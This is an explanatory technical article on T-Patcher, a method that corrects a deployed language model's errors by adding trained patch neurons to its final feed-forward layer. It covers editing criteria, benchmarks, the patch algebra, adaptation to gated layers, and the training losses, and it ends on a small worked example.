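# T-Patcher: correcting a language model's errors by adding patch neurons

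## What problem was T-Patcher built to solve?

T-Patcher, short for Transformer-Patcher, corrects a language model's errors after training. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Transformer-Patcher* for models already in use, where users run into wrong answers one at a time. It adds a few new neurons near the model's output and trains each one to correct a single mistake, leaving the original weights (the numbers that training has set) unchanged. It is a form of model editing, which aims to change what a trained model outputs for chosen inputs without retraining it or changing its other behaviour.

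Suppose a company runs a question-answering model online, and the model gives an outdated name when someone asks who the prime minister of the UK is. Everyone who asks gets the wrong name until somebody fixes it. The example comes from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), in which a model trained in 2019 might still prefer Theresa May to Boris Johnson, the prime minister in 2021. Some errors do more harm. Huang and colleagues cite a case in which Facebook's software translated "good morning" as "attack them", and an arrest followed.

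Engineers already had two obvious ways to correct a model's errors, but *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) explains the drawbacks of both. One is a lookup table of problem inputs and their correct answers, which overrides the model whenever an input matches. It is quick to set up and cannot affect the model's other answers. But an entry for "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" won't correct the answer to "Who is the UK PM?", and nobody can list every phrasing in advance. The other is to retrain the model from scratch on its original data plus the corrected examples. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this gives better results, but retraining a model with billions of weights takes a great deal of time and computing power, and the deployed model keeps giving the wrong answer in the meantime.

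Fine-tuning, which trains the existing model a little further on the one corrected example, is also a shortcut, but Mitchell and colleagues report that it tends to overfit. The model learns the new answer to that exact question, misses rephrasings of it, and gets worse on unrelated questions. As Sinitsin and colleagues point out, the prediction for any one input depends on all the weights in most networks, so changing them for one question changes them for every other question too. Mixing the original training data back in protects the unrelated answers better, but it does not help with rephrasings and requires keeping the whole training set.

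### What an edit has to achieve

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, give a compact definition of the goal. An edit starts from an input $x_e$ and a wanted output $y_e$ that the current model $f$ fails to produce. Around $x_e$ lies the editing scope, the set of inputs whose answers ought to change along with it. The edited model $f'$ should then satisfy

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is in the editing scope,} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

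Researchers split this into three criteria, which the prime minister example illustrates:

- Reliability: the edited model gives the wanted answer on the edited input itself. Asked "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", it answers Boris Johnson.
- Generality: the correction carries over to other inputs it should affect. Asked "Who is the UK PM?", the model again answers Boris Johnson.
- Locality: behaviour on unrelated inputs stays as it was. Asked which team Messi plays for, the model answers as it did before the edit.

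Reliability is easy to check, but generality is harder because someone has to decide which inputs count as equivalent to the edited one. Huang and colleagues formally define these as all inputs with the same right answer, and give rephrased sentences as an example. Taken literally, this definition would make a large share of all claims equivalent in a true-or-false task. Their experiments sensibly use rephrasings, so the generality score in their tests measures only whether the edit also works on reworded inputs.

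Definitions of locality also vary. Yao and colleagues require an unrelated answer to stay the same, whether it is right or wrong, while the formula of Huang and colleagues requires it to be right. A model that gave the same wrong answer about Messi's team before and after the edit would pass the first test and fail the second.

The criteria have changed over time. In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues asked for reliability, locality and efficiency (low running time and memory), with no separate requirement for rephrasings. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, list general capabilities alongside reliability, generality and locality, meaning that broad skills such as reasoning and following instructions should survive the edits. A handful of unrelated trivia questions can easily miss damage to these skills.

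### Errors that keep arriving

Most early work tested one edit at a time. The experimenter corrected one error, measured the result, and restored the original model before correcting the next. Huang and colleagues argued that this poorly reflects deployment, where new errors keep turning up, the same error can bother many users, and nobody restores the old model between fixes. They therefore made sequential editing the task, in which the same model receives one edit after another and keeps all the earlier ones.

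Formally, the model starts as $f_0$ and meets a stream of inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with right answers $y_1, y_2, \dots$. At step $t$,

$$f_t = \begin{cases} f_{t-1} & \text{if } f_{t-1}(x_t) = y_t, \\ \mathrm{ME}(f_{t-1}, x_t, y_t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where ME is the editing method. The editor steps in only when the current model is wrong, and it works on the model that all the previous edits have left behind. An edit can therefore prevent later errors, or cause new ones that need edits of their own. Huang and colleagues add a condition that has no counterpart in one-off editing: $f_t$ must still answer correctly on every input that an earlier edit fixed. If the correction for the prime minister disappears when the model learns a footballer's new club, the first user's complaint comes back.

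Huang and colleagues also edited their models on inputs the models actually got wrong. Earlier studies usually invented the edits, for instance by replacing a right answer with a random one.

Later results support the choice of sequential editing as the problem to solve. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested editors under conditions close to ordinary use, and their average success fell to about 10% after only 1,000 sequential edits. It did not test T-Patcher, so the figure shows how hard the task is but not how well T-Patcher would do. Recent papers, including that of Jung and colleagues, often call this setting "lifelong editing".

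Researchers have tried several ways to edit a language model. Fine-tuning editors train existing weights further on the corrected example, usually with some limit on how much else may change. Meta-learning editors train a second network in advance to turn each correction into a change of weights. Locate-then-edit methods look for the weights that hold a particular fact and rewrite them. Memory-based editors store corrections outside the model and retrieve the relevant one when a new input arrives. T-Patcher belongs to a fifth group, which adds parameters. It freezes the original weights and trains extra ones alongside them.

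### The datasets

Five datasets supply most of the evidence on these methods.

- FEVER, from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, holds 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences and labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information; Huang and colleagues use a two-label version and have the model judge each claim without looking anything up.
- zsRE, from Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, contains over 30 million examples built from crowd-written question templates for 120 relations, such as "Who is X married to?"; editing researchers use the questions without the accompanying text, so the model must answer from memory.
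- CounterFact, from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, has 21,919 records, each pairing a false statement to insert (Pierre Curie worked in medicine, say) with paraphrases and with prompts about similar subjects whose answers should not move.
- MQuAKE, from Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, asks questions that chain two to four facts, with 9,218 instances built on invented edits and 1,868 on real changes in the world.
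- UniEdit, from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, draws 311,000 entries from the knowledge base Wikidata across 25 subject domains, each with an edit, a generality test and a locality test.

These datasets use the same names for different tests. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact partly because the damage from an edit tends to show up on neighbouring subjects, and the unrelated questions in zsRE are too remote from the edit to detect much of it. MQuAKE tests generality far beyond rewording. If the prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" must also change.

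Older MQuAKE scores should be interpreted with some care. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that edits belonging to other instances made the listed answer wrong in 998 of the 3,000 instances in the commonly used subset. Zhong and colleagues corrected the subset in September 2024.

### Tokens and teacher forcing

T-Patcher works on transformers, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To write an answer, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, adds one to the text (in the simplest scheme, the highest-scoring), and repeats.

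Huang and colleagues count each misclassified input or wrongly generated token as one mistake, and T-Patcher adds one neuron for each mistake. An answer of several tokens can contain several mistakes, which are tricky to count because one wrong token early on can throw off everything after it. They count under teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens while each next token is scored. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester joins the question to the correct answer, runs the model over the whole text once, and reads off a prediction at every answer position.

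The test set of Yang and colleagues includes the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", with the answer "Horacio Coppola". Suppose each name is one token and the model's first choice is "Paul". If it generated freely, it would continue from "Paul" and probably never reach "Coppola". Under teacher forcing, it is given "Horacio" for the second step regardless, and if it then predicts "Coppola", only one mistake is counted. This suits building a correction because it identifies the position that needs fixing.

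Teacher forcing is more doubtful as a way of grading the edited model. Yang and colleagues found that editors that scored about 96% on the field's usual tests averaged 38.5% when the model had to write its own answers. Their stricter test also changed the prompts, the stopping rule and the grading, so teacher forcing does not explain the whole gap. They attribute most of it to teacher forcing combined with cutting off the output at the length of the correct answer. In a cleaner comparison, Jung and colleagues tested AlphaEdit, a recent locate-then-edit method, on a corrected version of MQuAKE. Its reliability was 0.912 under teacher forcing and 0.604 when the model generated freely.

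Much of the inflation comes from partial credit. In the example above, counting matching tokens gives half marks for an answer the model would never have given. If every token is right under teacher forcing, a model that always picks its top-scoring token will also write the full answer unaided, given the same prompt. But it may then keep writing, and Yang and colleagues found that some editing methods cause the model to add false material after a correct answer.

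### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Inside the transformer, each token position has a hidden vector, a list of numbers that represents the text up to that point (or, in some models, the whole input). The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to the hidden vector. After the last block, the model turns the final vector into scores for the next token or into a class label.

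The feed-forward layer has a wide row of neurons in the middle. Call the vector that enters it the query, $q$. Its computation is

$$a = \mathrm{Act}(q \cdot K + b_k), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}(q) = a \cdot V + b_v.$$

Each column of $K$ is one neuron's key, and the matching row of $V$ is the same neuron's value. The layer compares the query with every key by taking a dot product, adds a bias, and applies the function Act. One common choice for Act is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and it sets how much of the neuron's value the layer adds to its output. (Attention has its own queries, keys and values, which are unrelated.)

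Suppose, for example, that there are two neurons with zero biases and the query is (1, 2). The first neuron has key (1, 0) and value (0, 3). Its activation is 1, so it adds (0, 3) to the output. The second has key (0, −1), whose dot product with the query is −2. ReLU turns this into 0, so the neuron adds nothing, whatever its value.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argued that trained models use the feed-forward layer as a kind of memory. They took a 16-layer language model, sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every sampled key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to military phrases ending in "base" or "bases". Keys in lower layers mostly responded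 to surface features such as the last word, while keys in upper layers tended to respond to meaning.

The values gave weaker results. In the upper layers, the token that a value most favoured matched the actual next token of its key's top example up to about 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above chance (0.0004%). A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. So the model's own neurons mostly produce predictions in combination. The key-value reading is still used despite these results, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) starts from the same formula.

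T-Patcher relies on only part of what Geva and colleagues claimed, and it works whether or not the existing neurons have meanings that people can recognise. The layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron, so an engineer can add a term without changing the others. The layer also treats each position separately, so every wrong token traces back to one query entering the last feed-forward layer, and the new neuron's key can be made to match that query.

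## What is a patch neuron, and how does it change the output?

A patch neuron is one extra neuron in the model's last feed-forward layer. Like the neurons already there, it has a key, a bias and a value. In Huang and colleagues' equations, it only adds one term to the layer's output.

### Adding one neuron to the layer

As before, the unpatched layer outputs $\mathrm{FFN}(q) = a \cdot V + b_v$, with activations $a = \mathrm{Act}(q \cdot K + b_k)$. Take BERT base, a 110-million-weight model that Huang and colleagues used for judging claims. Its query $q$ has 768 numbers, and the layer has 3,072 neurons, so $K$ has 3,072 columns and $V$ has 3,072 rows. To add a patch, T-Patcher appends a column $k_p$ to $K$, a number $b_p$ to $b_k$, and a row $v_p$ to $V$. The layer now has 3,073 neurons and computes

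$$[a \;\; a_p] = \mathrm{Act}\big(q \cdot [K \;\; k_p] + [b_k \;\; b_p]\big), \qquad \mathrm{FFN}_p(q) = [a \;\; a_p] \cdot \begin{bmatrix} V \\ v_p \end{bmatrix} + b_v.$$

The function Act works on each number separately, so the original 3,072 activations come out as before. The new one is $a_p = \mathrm{Act}(q \cdot k_p + b_p)$. Multiplying out the second equation gives

$$\mathrm{FFN}_p(q) = a \cdot V + a_p \cdot v_p + b_v = \mathrm{FFN}(q) + a_p \cdot v_p.$$

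Adding a patch neuron to a feed-forward layer doesn't change the activations of the layer's existing neurons, because the layer doesn't rescale activations to add up to one. Attention does rescale its weights this way, so a new entry there would take some weight away from all the old ones.

The two-neuron layer from the previous section gave the output (0, 3) for the query (1, 2). If we add a patch with key (0, 1), bias −1 and value (5, 0), the dot product of the query and the key is 2, and adding the bias gives 1. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the patch adds (5, 0) and the output becomes (5, 3). For the query (1, 0.5), the dot product plus the bias is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so the output is (0, 3) with or without the patch.

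### When the patch is silent

If $a_p = 0$, the added term is zero and $\mathrm{FFN}_p(q) = \mathrm{FFN}(q)$. The patch is in the last feed-forward layer, so it doesn't change anything earlier in the model. So if $a_p = 0$ at every position of an input, the edited model gives exactly the same output as before, which fine-tuning can't guarantee.

The guarantee is exact for ReLU but only approximate for the models in the original experiments. BERT and BART (the model Huang and colleagues used for question answering) both use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is close to but not exactly zero for very negative inputs. For example, GELU(−3) is about −0.004. Huang and colleagues therefore treat a patch as inactive when $q \cdot k_p + b_p$ is −3 or lower, and their training method pushes this value below −3 on unrelated inputs. Between −3 and 0, GELU falls as low as −0.17, so a patch with a value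 in that range slightly shifts the output in the opposite direction to its correction.

Huang and colleagues measured these leaks. On its own mistake, a patch had an average absolute activation of 10.25 in fact-checking and 6.78 in question answering. On mistakes from earlier edits, the average was 0.00 to two decimals. On randomly chosen test examples, it was 0.05 in fact-checking and 0.10 in question answering. Both test-example averages are well above 0.004, so some unrelated queries land above the threshold. But the average leak is only about 0.5% of the patch's activation on its own mistake in fact-checking, and about 1.5% in question answering.

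### A worked example

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it gives London a score of 2.0, Paris 1.5 and Rome 0.3. It answers London. T-Patcher adds a patch whose value, for each unit of activation, shifts the three scores by (−0.3, +0.5, 0). On this question the patch has an activation of 2:

| | London | Paris | Rome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score before the patch | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
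| Shift (activation 2 × value) | −0.6 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Score after the patch | 1.4 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

The answer is now Paris. London led by 0.5 and each unit of activation closes the gap by 0.8, so any activation above 0.625 would have been enough. The correction therefore still works for some rephrasings. If a reworded question produces a slightly different query and the activation drops from 2 to 1, Paris still wins by 2.0 to 1.7. If the activation drops to 0.5, London wins again and the correction doesn't carry over to that rewording.

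The example leaves out three things that stand between the patch and the scores. A real value vector has 768 numbers in these models, and none of them is the score of a particular word. The actual computation is closer to

$$\text{scores} = W \cdot \mathrm{Norm}\big(h + \mathrm{FFN}(q) + a_p \cdot v_p\big).$$

Here $h$ is the residual connection, a copy of the hidden vector that bypasses the feed-forward layer and is added to its output. The patch therefore has to outweigh whatever $h$ and the layer's own output contribute to the wrong answer.

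Norm is the normalisation step, which rescales the combined vector to a standard size, so the shift in the scores is roughly proportional to the activation only when the activation is small. Doubling a huge activation changes the scores very little, because the patch's term already dominates the vector and Norm scales it back down.

$W$ is the output matrix, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector. BART has about 50,000 tokens, so the vector's 768 numbers can't set all the scores independently. Pushing the vector towards the row for Paris also raises the scores of tokens with similar rows, and the zero for Rome is an idealisation. These side effects matter little for the edited question, where Paris only needs the highest score, but they matter more if the patch fires where it shouldn't, because it then shifts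 thousands of scores at once.

Training finds a suitable $v_p$ by backpropagating the error on the edited example through $W$ and Norm. It also uses extra losses to control when the patch fires.

### One patch for each mistake

In the fact-checking task, each edit adds exactly one patch. BERT produces a hidden vector at every position of the claim, but Huang and colleagues' classifier reads only the vector at the start marker, so there is only one query to match.

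In question answering, BART writes its answer one token at a time, so an edit adds one patch for each token that is wrong under teacher forcing, up to five per edited example. For instance, if both names in "Horacio Coppola" are wrong, the edit adds two patches.

With $n$ patches, the same algebra gives

$$\mathrm{FFN}_p(q) = \mathrm{FFN}(q) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \cdot v_i, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{Act}(q \cdot k_i + b_i).$$

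The layer compares every patch with the query at every position of every input, including inputs unrelated to the edit. The formula doesn't restrict a patch to its own token, so only training can keep it from activating elsewhere. If the patch for "Horacio" also activates one position later, it makes the model more likely to write "Horacio" again when it should write "Coppola".

Within one answer, later patches also depend on earlier ones. The patch for the second token is trained on a query computed with the correct first token in place. When the edited model later generates the answer on its own, it produces that query only if the first patch works. Otherwise, the second patch may receive a query it was not trained on.

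The model also has to stop properly after the answer, and other models edited with T-Patcher sometimes fail to. Chen and colleagues used T-Patcher to teach GPT2-XL, an older 1.5-billion-weight model from OpenAI, that a certain nebula lies in the constellation "Cepheus (Cep, Cephei)". The edited model wrote "Cepheus" and then kept repeating "(Cep)". In another case it kept repeating "Carl Friedrich". Chen and colleagues do not explain these loops, but the formula suggests a likely cause. A patch that fires after one token will probably fire again when the text returns to a similar point, and it will add the same value each time.

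### How much a patch adds to the model

A patch in a layer of width 768 has 768 numbers in its key, one in its bias and 768 in its value, or 1,537 in total. At the usual four bytes per number, the patch takes up about 6 kilobytes.

In their longest fact-checking run, Huang and colleagues made 998 edits with one patch each. At 1,537 numbers per patch, this adds about 1.5 million numbers to a model of 110 million, which matches the 1.4% growth they report. For question answering, they report 4.5% growth after 2,308 edits. BART base has 139 million weights, so 4.5% is about 6.3 million numbers, or some 4,070 patches. That is roughly 1.8 patches per edit, so the typical edited answer had one or two wrong tokens and the cap of five probably mattered little.

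These percentages are small because they compare the patches with the whole model. The last feed-forward layer, which starts with 3,072 neurons in both models, grows much more. The patches widen it by about a third in the fact-checking run and more than double it in the question-answering run, which uses BART.

Each patch adds a smaller share of weights to a larger model. A patch's size grows in proportion to the width of the hidden vector, but most of the model's weight matrices grow with the square of the width, and larger models usually have more layers too. At a width of 4,096, which is typical for models of 6 to 8 billion weights, a patch of the original design has 8,193 numbers. A thousand of these patches would add about 0.1% to an 8-billion-weight model.

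### Why the last layer?

T-Patcher could in principle add its neurons to any feed-forward layer. Huang and colleagues chose the last one mainly because no later block can undo the correction. A change in the middle of the model passes through more attention and feed-forward layers, whose frozen weights may well restore the original answer. After the last layer, only the normalisation and the output matrix remain.

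According to the T-Patcher paper, this lets an edit adjust the output "to any result", which is slightly too strong. If a token's row in the output matrix is an average of other tokens' rows, its score is the average of their scores and can never be the single highest. The unedited model could not have given that token the single highest score either, so this limit comes from the output matrix, not from patching.

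The last layer also confines the change to one position. In a lower layer, a patch that fires at one token alters a hidden vector that later attention layers then mix into other positions. After the last feed-forward layer there is no more attention, so the patch affects only the prediction at the position where it fires. (If the model then writes a different token, that token does of course influence what follows.)

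Putting the patch in the last layer also makes training faster. Training a patch takes many passes over the same example, and the layers below the patch give the same results every time because their weights are frozen. Those results can be computed once and reused. With a patch in the last layer, each training step repeats only the final feed-forward layer and the output step, whereas a patch in the bottom layer would require rerunning nearly the whole model.

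To test the choice, Huang and colleagues patched each layer of BART's decoder in turn. The decoder is the half of the model that generates the answer, and in BART base it has six layers, numbered 0 to 5. Patches in layers 0 and 1 did not produce effective edits. From layer 2 upwards the edits worked, and the choice of layer mostly affected generality, which rose from 0.74 at layer 2 to 0.81 at layer 5.

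Huang and colleagues suggest that bottom-layer patches fail because they disturb every token in the sequence, which makes them hard to train. To explain the rise in generality, they cite earlier research which found that lower layers encode surface features of the text and upper layers encode meaning. Two phrasings of one question should then produce more similar queries near the top, so a key that matches one is more likely to match the other. This explanation is plausible and agrees with what Geva and colleagues found about keys in lower and upper layers. But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, since a higher patch also has fewer layers above it that could distort the correction. The experiment also covers only one small model on one task, so it is decent evidence against the bottom layers but rather weak evidence that the very last layer is best in a model with 30 or 40 layers.

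Later users have mostly kept the original choice of patching the final layer. Chen and colleagues put the patches in layer 47 of GPT2-XL, layer 27 of GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion weights) and layer 31 of Llama-3.1 8B, the final layer of each. They applied ROME, Meng and colleagues' locate-then-edit method, to layers 17, 5 and 5 of the same models, respectively. ROME aims to edit the layer that most influences how the model recalls a fact, and later layers can then use the changed fact. T-Patcher's correction happens in the final layer, so no later layer can undo it. The lack of later layers to use the correction may also keep it from spreading to related facts.

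### Gated layers in newer models

The equations so far describe the feed-forward layers of BERT, BART, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. Llama and Qwen, two widely used families of open models from Meta and Alibaba, have a different kind, called a gated layer. Each neuron there compares the query with two vectors, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and multiplies the results:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(q \cdot g_i) \times (q \cdot u_i).$$

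SiLU is another smooth relative of ReLU. The layer's output is still a sum of activations times values, so adding a neuron adds one term without changing the others. But the 2023 equations give a patch a single key and a bias, and they don't define how to compute its activation in a gated layer.

There are two natural ways to adapt it. One is to leave the patch ungated and add its output next to that of the gated layer:

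$$\mathrm{FFN}_p(q) = \mathrm{FFN}_{\text{gated}}(q) + \mathrm{Act}(q \cdot k_p + b_p) \cdot v_p.$$

This keeps the original design intact, and the engineer can use ReLU for the patch, whatever activation function the rest of the layer uses, so that the patch outputs exactly zero when inactive. The other option is to make the patch a full gated neuron with both a $g_p$ and a $u_p$, which takes about 50% more parameters and requires a different rule for when the patch fires. In the original design, a positive $q \cdot k_p + b_p$ means that the patch is active and shifts the output in the intended direction. In a gated neuron, the second factor can be negative and reverse that shift, or it can be large and amplify an unwanted activation that should have been negligible.

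The ungated version also has a problem if an implementation reuses the layer's own activation function, which is SiLU. At −3, the threshold Huang and colleagues chose, SiLU outputs about −0.14, a leak about 35 times the size of GELU's. The threshold would have to be around −7.5 for SiLU to leak as little as GELU does at −3.

Published reports of tests on gated models do not state which version was used. For Llama-3.1 8B, Chen and colleagues report that T-Patcher trains extra neurons in the feed-forward part of the final layer. They list the optimiser, the learning rate (0.01) and the number of training steps (75), but do not mention the gate. The same group ran T-Patcher on two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 8 billion weights. For those tests, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, say only that the settings for existing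 methods follow those reported with EasyEdit, a toolkit for model editing.

Related work does not settle the matter. In *Towards Unified Multimodal Editing with Enhanced Knowledge Collaboration*, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2024) add neurons in the same way to models that handle both images and text, and they give the same equation for a plain layer without a gate. In the notes to their code, they say that this part follows T-Patcher's implementation, and they name two models, BLIP2-OPT and MiniGPT-4. The equation fits BLIP2-OPT, whose language model has plain ReLU layers, but MiniGPT-4 is built on a descendant of Llama, which has gated layers. The instructions that Huang and colleagues published with the original code don't resolve this either, because they cover only BERT on FEVER and BART on zsRE.

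In the UniEdit tests, T-Patcher was less reliable on Llama-3.1 than on GPT2-XL or GPT-J. This might be because Llama-3.1 is larger or more recent, or because the patch fits its gated layers badly. We can't tell which without knowing how the patch computed its activation, so the scores on newer models are harder to interpret.

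## How is a patch trained to fire only on its own mistake?

Only training can make a patch respond to one mistake and ignore everything else. Huang and colleagues train each patch on a single example of the mistake, along with a large store of queries from other inputs. For each mistake, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the model on the edited example under teacher forcing, and record the query $q_e$ that enters the last feed-forward layer at the position of the mistake.
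2. Add a patch whose key is $q_e / |q_e|^2$.
3. Train the patch's key, bias and value, and freeze all other weights, including those of earlier patches.
4. Stop training and leave the patch in the layer.

Step 2 sets the key to the query divided by its squared length, so the dot product of the two is exactly 1. With a bias of zero, the patch is therefore active on its mistake from the start. If the keys were random, about half of all patches would start inactive, and an inactive ReLU neuron passes no error signal back to its key.

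But the starting key is far too broad. If another query has the same length as $q_e$ and lies at an angle $\theta$ to it, its dot product with the key is $\cos\theta$, so the patch fires on every query within 90 degrees of $q_e$.

The patch's value starts as a random vector, unrelated to the right answer. T-Patcher represents each entry as the product of two trainable numbers, one starting at a random value between 0 and 1 and the other starting at 5. Huang and colleagues chose 5 so that the patch would dominate the values already in the layer. The product also speeds up training. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each trainable number at every step by roughly the learning rate, here 0.01, however strong or weak the error signal. A change of 0.01 in the first factor changes the product by about 0.05, so the value moves at least five times as fast as an ordinary weight.

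Each training batch consists of the edited example repeated eight times. The repetition changes the average error only if the model uses dropout, which randomly switches off some of its hidden numbers during training. The copies then act as eight slightly different versions of the example.

### The four losses

Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses. Three of them depend on the number a patch computes before it applies Act, which is called the pre-activation:

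$$z(q) = q \cdot k_p + b_p.$$

The edit loss, $\ell_e$, is the original task's loss on the edited example. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. In the earlier example of London and Paris, the patch raises the probability of Paris from 0.34 to 0.69, which lowers the loss from 1.08 to 0.37.

The activation loss pushes up the pre-activation on the patch's own mistake:

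$$\ell_a = e^{-z(q_e)}.$$

The activation loss is 0.37 at the start, when $z(q_e) = 1$, and below 0.01 once $z(q_e)$ reaches 5. The edit loss already favours a patch that corrects the answer, but its gradient passes through Act, so it can't reactivate a ReLU patch that outputs zero on its own mistake. The activation loss can, because it uses the number before Act. Training on the edit loss alone can also produce a patch with a weak activation and a large value, so a paraphrase that activates the patch less strongly may not activate it enough. A higher activation on the mistake itself should help with this. None of Huang and colleagues' ablations (tests that remove one part of a method to measure its contribution) drops the activation loss, so nobody knows how much it helps in practice.

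The other two losses keep the patch from firing on other inputs. Nobody can list all the inputs a patch should ignore, so T-Patcher uses a sample of them, the memory set. In the main experiments, this set holds queries from 40,000 training examples, and Huang and colleagues update it as the edits proceed. Each query is stored as a vector of 768 numbers rather than as text, so 40,000 of them take up about 123 megabytes. T-Patcher uses them only to train patches. The stored queries stay valid indefinitely, because patches in the last feed-forward layer can't change the query that a given text produces.

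Write $q_i$ for the stored queries, and let $S$ be a function that takes the exponential of every number in a list and averages the 1,000 largest results. The two memory losses are

$$\ell_{m1} = S\big(z(q_i) - \beta\big), \qquad \ell_{m2} = S\big(z(q_i) - z(q_e) - \gamma\big).$$

The first term lowers the patch's pre-activations on the stored queries, and the second lowers them relative to its pre-activation on its own mistake. The aim is to get even the highest stored pre-activation below the limit $\beta$, but Huang and colleagues found the average of the top 1,000 more efficient to optimise than the maximum.

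The full training loss is

$$\ell_p = \ell_e + a\,\ell_a + m\,(\ell_{m1} + \ell_{m2}), \qquad a = 1, \; m = 10.$$

Huang and colleagues chose these weights so that the extra losses would have the same order of magnitude as the edit loss. For GELU models such as BERT and BART, the limit $\beta$ is −3 and the desired gap between the mistake and the stored queries is 3 ($\gamma = -3$ in the formula above). For ReLU models, both are zero.

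If an answer contains several mistakes, T-Patcher trains the patches for all of them together, starting each patch from its own query. The activation loss averages the exponentials for the five patches with the weakest pre-activations on their own mistakes, which covers every patch because an edit adds at most five. This loss doesn't penalise a patch for firing at another token of the same answer, and the memory losses do so only if a similar query is in the memory set. Otherwise, only the edit loss, which covers the whole answer, can discourage this firing.

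### Why −3 is not a hard threshold

The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ look like thresholds, but in these formulas they only change how heavily the memory losses count. Subtracting a constant inside an exponential is the same as multiplying the result by a fixed number:

$$e^{z - \beta} = e^{-\beta} \cdot e^{z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ell_{m1} = e^{-\beta} \cdot S\big(z(q_i)\big).$$

With $\beta = -3$ the factor is $e^3$, or about 20, so giving the first memory loss a weight of 10 is the same as setting $\beta = 0$ with a weight of about 200. The loss keeps pushing a stored query down after it reaches −3, with a gradient that shrinks smoothly but never reaches zero.

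The loss also gives a fairly small penalty for a few bad cases. Because it averages over 1,000 queries, one stored query with a pre-activation of 0 adds only about 0.2 to the total loss. A query at 2, which clearly fires the patch, adds about 1.5. Training may leave the patch firing on such a query if doing so lowers the edit loss by more than the added penalty.

As a result, training also has no natural end point. Suppose the patch already has a positive pre-activation on its own mistake and negative ones on all the stored queries. Each time the key and the bias double, all of these pre-activations double too, which lowers the activation loss and both memory losses. The patch's final strength therefore depends partly on the number of training steps, so a fixed step count, such as the 75 Chen and colleagues used on larger models, is effectively another setting that affects when the patch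 fires.

The second memory loss turns out to be closely related to the other two. With $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both at −3,

$$\ell_{m2} = e^{-z(q_e)} \cdot S\big(z(q_i) - \beta\big) = \ell_a \cdot \ell_{m1}$$

for a single patch. It therefore multiplies the weight on the activation loss by $1 + 10\,\ell_{m1}$. If the stored queries have pre-activations around 0 early in training, $\ell_{m1}$ is about 20 and the factor is about 200. Later, when the stored queries have fallen well below −3, the second memory loss nearly vanishes. Its main effect should then be to hold up the activation on the mistake early on, while the first memory loss is pulling everything down.

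Huang and colleagues give two versions of this loss. The formula above follows their version for several patches, in which the bias appears in both $z(q_i)$ and $z(q_e)$ and cancels out. Their version for a single patch uses $(q_i - q_e) \cdot k_p + b_p - \gamma$, where the bias remains and multiplies the loss by $e^{b_p}$. A bias of −3 therefore makes the loss about 20 times smaller. Training can reduce this loss by lowering the bias, without widening the gap between the mistake and the stored queries, so the version for several patches fits the stated purpose better.

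A later editor uses real cut-offs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, copy the value matrix of one feed-forward layer, store edits in the copy, and train a router to choose between the copy and the original for each input. The router uses an indicator $\Delta$, inspired by T-Patcher, which measures how much the layer's output would change if the copy replaced the original. For an edited input $x_e$ and an unrelated input $x_i$, the routing loss is

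$$\max(0, \Delta(x_i) - \alpha) + \max(0, \beta - \Delta(x_e)) + \max\big(0, \gamma - (\Delta(x_e) - \Delta(x_i))\big).$$

(The constants are unrelated to T-Patcher's.) Each term becomes exactly zero once the input is on the right side of its limit, and then stops affecting training. When the model is in use, WISE also applies a hard threshold, equal to the smallest indicator recorded on any edit. Inputs that don't exceed it go through the original matrix. *REPAIR* (2025), a more recent editor that keeps its edits in similar side memories, also trains its routing with a margin-based loss and a preset threshold. T-Patcher has no router, so the patch's own activation determines whether the patch affects an input.

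### An example in two dimensions

Suppose queries have only two numbers, the model uses ReLU, and the query at the mistake is (3, 4). Its squared length is 25, so the starting key is (0.12, 0.16). Suppose training then multiplies the key by 5, giving (0.6, 0.8), and sets the bias to −3. The pre-activations for four queries are:

| Query | Before training | After training | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
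| (3, 4), the mistake | 1 | 2 | fires |
| (3.2, 3.6), a close paraphrase | 0.96 | 1.8 | fires |
| (2.4, 1.8), a looser paraphrase | 0.58 | −0.12 | silent, so the correction is missed |
| (2, 1), an unrelated question | 0.4 | −1 | silent |

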